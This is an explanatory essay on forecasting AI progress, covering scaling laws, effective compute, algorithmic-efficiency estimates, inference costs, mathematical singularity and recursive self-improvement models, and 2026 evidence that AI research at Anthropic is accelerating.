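Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that across AI research as a whole, computing resources doubled about every two years while papers and patents doubled every ten. They explain the difference with a standard formula from economics, in which output is proportional to computing to the power 0.2 times the number of researchers to the power 0.8. Five doublings of computing then double the output if the number of researchers stays the same. The 0.2 is the share of research organisations'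 output that doesn't go to staff pay, and was not chosen to fit the AI data. But papers and patents are a poor measure of what AI can do, and their index of benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years.

### What scaling laws measure

Researchers know the relation between computing and performance most precisely for language models. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, averaged over a body of text. A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 0.5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

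A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers use more resources. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, starts from a law that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed two years earlier:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. Reducing both errors requires a larger model and more data, and training compute grows roughly in proportion to N times D.

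If developers divide their compute well between model size and training data, the removable part of the loss falls as a small power of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.154 with different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the removable loss with the smaller exponent and 30% with the larger. Halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with the smaller exponent and about 90 times with the larger.

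These scaling laws are good evidence that more compute will keep improving prediction, but much weaker evidence about useful ability. The loss depends on the text, so losses on different datasets aren't comparable. It is also an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with whether a model can find the error in a proof. Some of the most valuable changes barely affect the loss. For instance, training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making the original training any more efficient.

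Test scores measure ability more directly than loss does, but they don't rise in proportion to compute either. As models improve, their scores on a test follow an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while the test is much too hard for them and levelling off near 100% once it is much too easy. So models can fail a hard test for years and then suddenly succeed, even though their loss fell steadily throughout.

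### Effective compute

Developers also find ways to get more from the same number of operations. Forecasters add this to the hardware trend by means of effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give an equation from which one can derive it:

Capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Capability is a single score that they estimated from 38 benchmarks. The derivation takes three steps:

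1. Better algorithms raise b by some amount Δb, so a model trained with F operations now scores k × ln(F) + b + Δb.
2. To reach that score with the old algorithms, a developer would need a larger amount of compute, F′, for which k × ln(F′) + b equals the new score.
3. Solving for F′ gives F′ = F × e^(Δb/k). F′ is the effective compute, and e^(Δb/k) is the algorithmic gain.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Models within a generation share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an algorithmic gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. But k differed across the three generations, and the full range of estimates for the gain was 1 to 50 times a year.

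Suppose that training compute itself grows fivefold every year. The table shows what the different estimates of the algorithmic gain do to the total.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Doubling time | Time to gain a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 5 times | 5.2 months | 8.6 years |
| 3 | 15 times | 3.1 months | 5.1 years |
| 6 | 30 times | 2.4 months | 4.1 years |
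| 50 | 250 times | 1.5 months | 2.5 years |

Annual factors of 3 and 6 are both credible estimates, but their results differ 32-fold after five years. If a forecaster's threshold is a fixed amount of effective compute, the waiting time varies by a factor of more than three across the full range of estimates, from 1 to 50.

The uncertainty about capability is smaller than the table suggests, because the estimates of k and the algorithmic gain are not independent. Ho and colleagues observed that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, then divided that improvement between compute and algorithms. For the third generation of Llama models, k was only 0.12, so more compute added little capability and the algorithmic gain had to be large, at about 20 times a year. For the second generation, k was 0.20 and the gain was about 4 times a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year,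 the two pairs of estimates imply almost the same progress, 0.59 and 0.58 units a year. A forecaster who combines the higher algorithmic gain with the higher k will count the same progress twice.

If training compute stopped growing, progress would slow by about a third under the first version and by more than half under the second. This difference matters a great deal for forecasts based on hardware, and the evidence doesn't show which version is right.

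### Leaders and followers

Estimates of algorithmic progress run much higher when they describe developers who are catching up. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper combines estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, the author drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, while a weighted average of the lines gave about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

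Ho and colleagues studied how much algorithmic progress contributes to the most capable models. MIRI asked how quickly others can reproduce, with less compute, what a leading model can already do. Followers have an advantage because they can train on the leading model's output, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on.

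Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability but doesn't help anyone go beyond it. A forecaster should therefore not multiply fivefold growth in compute by MIRI's 20 and expect the best models to gain 100-fold a year. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the extra compute behind them could distort the relation between a model's capability and its own training compute. MIRI's figure is more useful for estimating how soon after a breakthrough a less wealthy developer could repeat it.

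The figure is also shaky. The longer version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, on LessWrong, lists rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year for different scores. The highest rate comes from six models released within seven months. A commenter objected that the wide spread shows the method is unreliable, and suspected that a few models trained with a lot of compute for their ability drove the result. When the author removed two of these models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The suspicion was therefore mostly wrong, but the objection about the spread still holds.

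Calculating the rate of efficiency improvement from models released close together can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year. The comparison shows only that the two companies differed in efficiency that summer.

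### Gains that grow with scale

Effective compute is the product of two numbers, which assumes that better algorithms help small and large models by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models of two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM, an older design, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares the tokens in a passage directly with one another and underlies nearly all current language models.

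The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. Most other improvements since then, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every size tested. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over the LSTM, including the one from switching to Transformers, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but the combined changes gave only 7.9 times.

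A second change whose benefit depended on scale was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Following a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, developers put most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size. The earlier approach wasted almost no compute in small models but more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching to Transformers improved efficiency 352-fold and the better balance improved it 3.7-fold. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold when smaller improvements are included, with these two changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

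Growth in compute can show up in the statistics as progress in algorithms. In a series of increasingly large Transformers of the same modern design, efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, because the LSTM's disadvantage grows with size. The same models are twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size. The calculation uses compute growth of about 4.1-fold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the design look about 2.2 times as efficient relative to the LSTM.

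Suppose the threefold algorithmic gain in the worked example above is measured against the LSTM. Fivefold growth in compute would by itself produce an apparent gain of about 1.7 times, leaving about 1.7 times for new ideas. If developers then stopped increasing their compute, effective compute would grow by about 1.7 times a year, not the 3 times that simple multiplication predicts.

An earlier estimate showed signs of the same problem. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, equivalent to effective compute doubling every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the improvement in algorithms would have looked smaller with an easier target and larger with a harder one. This is because early designs could reach an easy target with some extra compute, but might need an arbitrarily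 large amount to reach a hard one.

The size of the scale effect is uncertain. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. A better-tuned LSTM might also have scaled better. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, 6.5 times more than Gundlach and colleagues can account for. Better training data may explain part of the remainder, and Epoch AI suspects that data contributed more to recent progress than algorithms did. But even if the exact figures are wrong, a single multiplier for every developer at every size is hard to defend.

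### More ability with less training

A model trained with less compute can be more capable than its predecessor. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Yet on the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 in its high setting scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The difference of 0.56 is about a year's progress at the usual rate. With the average value of k, it equals a 28-fold increase in effective compute.

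Training compute leaves out the operations a model performs when it answers. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved, but these models have to perform the extra operations for every question.

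The operations spent on answers can exceed those spent on training. Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 10^15 FLOP per answer. A billion answers take 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the training compute. If the model reasons a hundred times as long, the same billion answers take 10^26 FLOP, ten times the training compute. Comparing this model with an older one by training compute alone would miss most of the computing behind its performance.

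Reasoning models also complicate the comparison with the brain. The brain-equivalent thresholds were based on the assumption that a machine running at the right rate would think at about human speed. A reasoning model can make up for a lower rate by taking longer, or do in a minute what takes a person an hour, so there is no single number of operations at which it becomes as capable as a person.

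### What an operation, a token and an answer cost

Users of AI systems usually pay by the token rather than by the operation, and they want a finished piece of work. The prices of an operation, a token and a finished piece of work have moved very differently. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs.

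| What the buyer gets | Change in price per year |
|---|---|
| A fixed rate of operations from AI hardware | About 1.3 times cheaper |
| A token from a model of fixed ability (earlier estimate by Cottier and colleagues) | 10 to 1,000 times cheaper |
| A benchmark run at a fixed score | About 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| A benchmark run on the best model available | 3 to 18 times dearer |

An answer can become more expensive even as the price per token falls, if the newer model uses many more tokens. If an older model answers a question with 500 tokens at $10 per million, the answer costs half a cent. If a newer model charges $2 per million but reasons for 20,000 tokens, the answer costs four cents, eight times as much.

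Whether the newer model is a better deal depends on how often each model is right. If the older one succeeds 5% of the time and the newer one 80%, a correct answer costs ten cents on average from the older model and five from the newer. This assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and try again after a wrong one, which is easy in some kinds of programming and hard in medicine. Gundlach and colleagues quote figures from Erol and colleagues showing that the average cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

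Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in price came from better algorithms. They used models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the price of these close to the cost of running them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left an improvement in algorithms of about 3 times a year. They slightly overcorrected for hardware, because they treated a 30% rise in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. Fixing this raises the estimate for the science questions from 3.2 to 3.5 times a year. For software repairs, there was so little data that the result is consistent with no fall in price.

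*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the threefold rate found by Gundlach and colleagues with an older estimate from Epoch AI and a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The three correspond to halving the required resources every seven and a half, eight and six months, respectively. The similarity may be a coincidence. Epoch AI's figure is for the compute needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running finished models, and a developer can improve either without the other.

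Some of the progress at the frontier also came from spending more. One early run of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, cost about $3,000 per task. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, performance on the science questions improved only about half as fast among models that offered the best score for their price. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software. A forecast based on the best score at any price will therefore overstate what an ordinary buyer gains in some fields but not in others.

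### Diminishing returns and thresholds

The philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to argue against the singularity hypothesis, whose supporters cite exponential growth in hardware as a reason to expect explosive growth in intelligence. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability, exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in ability. The chess record fits this pattern. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which at 242 Elo points per tenfold increase comes to a steady gain of 34 points a year.

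Thorstad's argument is strongest if computing grows exponentially, as it does in Kurzweil's more recent data. Logarithmic returns would then make ability grow only linearly. If computing had followed the double exponential in Kurzweil's 2005 formula, ability would have grown exponentially even with logarithmic returns. If computing grew hyperbolically, ability would still become infinite on the same date as computing, though it would grow much more slowly before then.

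The measured gain from additional computing also depends on the scale used for ability. Elo ratings are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten. Ten times the computing adds 242 points to a chess rating, which multiplies the odds by four. Returns diminish on both scales, but only ratings rise linearly when computing grows exponentially.

The main reply to Thorstad is that linear progress can still cross important thresholds. A chess program rated 400 points below the world champion has an expected score of 9% against him. With a steady gain of 34 points a year, it matches the champion's rating after 12 years, and after 24 its expected score is 91%.

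Performance on work that involves many steps can change even more abruptly. If a task has 100 steps and all of them have to succeed, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. An employer might see no use for the system at 95% and hand over the work at 99.9%, although the difference in accuracy per step is less than five percentage points.

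The reply works well against anyone who infers from diminishing returns that AI will never matter much. It gives less support to the singularity, because steady progress past the human level is enough for superintelligence, but an intelligence explosion requires progress to speed up afterwards. The reply also doesn't help predict dates, because it doesn't include an estimate of how much computing lies between today's systems and the threshold.

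Cost limits how long even linear progress can last. When price-performance doubles every two and a half years, a chess programmer with a fixed budget gets ten times the computing, and another 242 rating points, about every eight years. If hardware stopped getting cheaper and programs stopped improving, the next 242 points would cost ten times as much as the present machine, and the 242 after that a hundred times as much. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason as Moore's law ends. More capable machines could prevent this slowdown only by making computing or algorithms improve faster than people can improve them alone.

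## Models in which computing speeds up its own growth

Computing power can be a cause of progress as well as a measure of it. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, and AI researchers use AI systems to write and test code for their successors. In models with this feedback, the growth rate of computing power depends on its current level. Growth can stay steady, speed up without limit or fade, depending on how much each round of progress adds to the next.

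### Kurzweil's derivation

Kurzweil explained the reasoning behind his double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. In his model, V is the computing speed that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and the c's are constants.

1. Speed is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed: dW/dt = c₂V.
3. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and speed both grow exponentially.
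4. Spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). If the growth of knowledge is proportional to spending as well as speed, then dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.
5. The growth rate now rises exponentially too. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], a double exponential.

Kurzweil considered the first step conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it.

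The derivation fits poorly with the curve Kurzweil drew through the twentieth-century data. In the model, the growth rate of computing speed rises in proportion to spending. In the fitted formula, that rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or 1.2% a year, so spending should have risen 3.4-fold too. Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would imply nearly $300 billion a year in 1905, when the industry sold adding machines and punched-card tabulators. Spending must have grown far faster, so either each dollar bought less and less new knowledge or the curve has some other cause.

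He also derived a double exponential from the value of networks. If a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, n, its total value grows as n × log(n). Applying this to knowledge, W, gives dW/dt = W + W log(W), which produces a double exponential. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n² for the value of a network. That would give dW/dt = W², and knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil thought n² was too high, since the internet doesn't become twice as useful to him when it doubles in size. He also found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But Sandberg points out that an equation can describe growth accurately for a long time even if it stops being accurate before the date when it reaches infinity.

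### Spending that responds to progress

Sandberg objects mainly to the fourth step, in which Kurzweil has spending grow at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge, because better computers should enrich the economy that pays for them. If spending is proportional to knowledge, the equation becomes dW/dt = kW². Its solution is W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t), so knowledge becomes infinite at t = 1/(kW₀).

The date of the singularity depends heavily on how strongly spending responds to knowledge. If knowledge is doubling once a year today, the singularity comes in 1.4 years when spending rises in proportion to knowledge, in 14 years when it rises as knowledge to the power 0.1, and in 144 years when the power is 0.01.

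Sandberg writes that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would produce a finite-time singularity. This is slightly too strong, because spending that grew with the logarithm of knowledge would again give a double exponential. His objection still shows that Kurzweil's model stays finite only because of an assumption about budgets that Kurzweil did not defend.

### Solomonoff's computer scientists

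In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published a model of what happens once machines can do the work of computer scientists. He expected machine intelligence to become cheaper than human intelligence because a developer can train one machine at great expense and then copy it.

In Sandberg's version, C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on AI.

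- Spending adds machines to the community: dC/dt = Rx.
- The community improves the hardware: d(log x)/dt = AC.

If the original community doubles x every four years, A is log(2)/4, or 0.1733. The second equation can be written as dx/dt = ACx. Multiplying it by R and replacing Rx with dC/dt gives R(dx/dt) = AC(dC/dt). Integrating this from the starting values gives:

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

The time to the singularity is the integral of 1/[A(C² − 1)/2 + R] from C = 1 to infinity. Sandberg's printed dates are each about a tenth of a year later than the exact solution gives.

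| Annual spending, R | Initial growth of the community per year | Sandberg's figure | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 1% | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The discrepancy is too small to matter. More importantly, cutting spending a hundredfold increases the time until the singularity less than fivefold. At the lowest level of spending, the community doubles in 15 years, reaches ten times its original size five years after that, and becomes infinite 14 months later.

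These figures are measured from the point when machines reach nearly human ability, so they do not predict when that will happen. Solomonoff also assumed that a community twice the size halves the doubling time, however advanced the hardware already is. The history of chipmaking suggests otherwise, because steady progress in semiconductors has required an ever larger research effort.

### Moravec's variants

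Moravec built a model from Vinge's description of an intelligence explosion. In his first version, computer speed grows exponentially with knowledge, X, so V = e^X. He then varied who does the research:

- People working alone add knowledge at a constant rate, dX/dt = 1. Speed grows exponentially, as in the popular version of Moore's law.
- Computers working alone add knowledge in proportion to their speed, dX/dt = e^X. Knowledge follows X = log(−1/t), where t is negative and reaches zero at the singularity.
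- People and computers together give dX/dt = 1 + e^X, and speed follows V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

If people and computers both contribute to making computers faster, the singularity comes with little warning. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every 18 months. Computers would contribute only 1% as much as people ten years before the singularity, about 10% as much five years before, and an equal amount just 18 months before. For most of that decade, computer speed would appear to be growing at an ordinary exponential rate.

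Moravec came to think that V = e^X was far too optimistic and tried weaker links between knowledge and speed, many of which also led to a singularity. Sandberg's examples show that a small change in the growth formula can determine whether a singularity occurs. Knowledge that grows at the rate X(1 + log X), as in Kurzweil's network argument, stays finite at every date, but squaring the logarithm makes it infinite at a finite date.

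Hamacher, whom Sandberg also discusses, objected that such models treat the whole economy as one quantity and leave out competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. A chip designer may finish a better design in a day but still wait months for a factory to produce it.

### Would anyone notice?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks what a speed explosion would look like to those taking part. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that computing speed doubles every two years of research, so once AIs running on those computers do the research, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years.

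Hutter imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world. If extra computing speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, they notice no change, since a conversation takes the same number of thoughts as before. If the minds can see the outside world, it appears to slow down, and the people in it seem slower "but not dumber". If computing grew hyperbolically, the virtual society would live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time, and the outside world would appear to stop.

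People outside the virtual world would see the reverse. For a while they could record events inside it and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Neither the people inside nor those outside would necessarily see an intelligence explosion.

The result changes if only the minds speed up. They have more time to think about each observation but receive less new information per hour of thought. Hutter expects the extra time to improve their decisions up to some limit. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe, for example, can't play better by thinking faster.

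Operations per second measure the speed explosion directly and the intelligence explosion only indirectly. Hutter's virtual society depends on physical factories for new computers, so to minds running a thousand times faster than people, a month spent waiting for a chip would feel like more than 80 years.

### Effective compute and automated researchers

Recent models include software, which makes growth less dependent on factories. Better algorithms raise effective compute even without new chips. If AI systems do part of the research on algorithms, each improvement can make those systems better at finding the next one.

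In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a compute-centric model in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks as effective compute rises. This speeds up work on both chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further. Because automation is gradual, progress begins to accelerate well before an AI can replace a whole research team. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Davidson's framework as an early formal model of how AI could take off.

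The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, divides the process into stages. AI first takes over coding, then all of AI research, including the judgement to choose experiments, and later outperforms experts at every digital task. Faster research at each stage shortens the time to the next.

The project updated its dates in November 2026, after new evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic. In his review of the update, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi disagreed with the project, putting the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also warned that past data are noisy and that small changes in acceleration can move the predicted dates a long way. Sandberg's objection to Kurzweil shows the same sensitivity.

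### The returns parameter

Cunningham and colleagues start from a growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much increasing R speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder discoveries become as researchers use up the easy ones. The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady.

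Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing R with A then makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates if r is above one, since the exponent is then above one too, and slows if r is below one.

The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and that λ is one.

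| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.7 years |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for accelerating progress driven by this loop alone. If such an explosion is possible, a chip shortage will not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

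Estimates of r fall on both sides of one. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes r equal to one. But they also list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5-fold a year at the frontier to tenfold. With research effort still tripling, r would range from 0.8 to 2.1. Those two values correspond roughly to twelve years and less than two years in the table.

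Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. For the opposing view, it cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistent AI systems have found many results that people had missed. Both could be right, since a burst of easy discoveries can come before a long period of harder ones.

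### Whether scarce computing limits automated research

AI researchers need computing for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and similar work. The question is whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Suppose research effort is L^(1/3) × E^(2/3), where L is labour and E is computing for experiments. A thousand times as many AI researchers with the same computing produce only ten times the effort. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing to do anything useful, the extra researchers add nothing. But if they can choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones, the shortage of computing matters less.

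Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing by studying changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

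Computing may also limit what better algorithms can achieve. Much past algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Automated researchers could then keep improving A, but once A exceeded T, capability would stop rising until developers obtained more compute. However, developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building larger models, so the pattern may not be a law.

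AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. If two processes each use half of a system's computing, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an orchard. A laboratory that starts using AI agents might see a sudden jump in output and then a return to something like the old pace.

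More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and can ease the limits on computing. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to an extended version of their model, so that spending responds to progress, as Sandberg thought it should. They leave it out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

### How strong the loop is

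Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the research loop, here called G, by multiplying three numbers: the returns parameter, the proportional rise in research effort from a more capable AI, and the rise in capability from better algorithms. If G exceeds one, progress speeds up even when human staff and computing stay fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

They set r at one and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the capability score by Ho and colleagues. Multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the index. For G to reach one, each point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

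The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes G 0.56.

This result could easily change in either direction. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But the 9% estimate holds only if research effort rises as much as staff productivity. If labour is a third of the effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity multiplies total effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point. G then falls to about 0.19, and the loop would have to be more than five times as strong to sustain itself.

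That is close to the figure in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, which concluded that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In a 2026 note for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, two of the economists behind the 9% estimate called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

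### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Most of the evidence on how much AI accelerates AI research comes from the companies doing that research. Naam relied partly on OpenAI's records of how often its models completed research tasks with and without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam estimated that their success rate was 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks.

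The comparison supports Naam's warning against treating test results as a measure of research ability, though he acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. It is weaker evidence about the speed of research as a whole, because an assistant that often needs help can still save its user a lot of time. Anthropic's chart showed that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

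Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that it was, at least at Anthropic. The report followed 11 weeks of work with the company's staff and internal data, which included unreleased models. That access largely explains the disagreement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

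The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

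| Figure | Source |
|---|---|
| Staff about 4 times as productive with AI | Anthropic staff's own estimate |
| Code merged per engineer per day up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic's own count |
| Share of research compute used by internal coding models up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's own figure, July 2026 |
| 86% success without help on tasks of under 15 minutes | OpenAI's own records |
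| Model progress 1.7 times as fast as before | Anthropic's own estimate, before METR's report |
| Model progress 1.9 times as fast as before | METR, using Anthropic's index and data |
| Staff about 12 times as productive with AI | Anthropic staff, in informal polls that METR reported |

The staff polls are the weakest evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave them little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Lines of code are also a doubtful measure, since AI can write long programs that add little.

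METR's estimate of 1.9 is better evidence, but it depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

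Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident of this.

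Anthropic's safety policy includes a test for dramatic acceleration, meaning a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought the company had already crossed this threshold. McCandlish promised a separate report on whether it had. An estimate of 1.9 with a lower bound of 1.5 doesn't settle the question, particularly because the test requires the faster pace to last.

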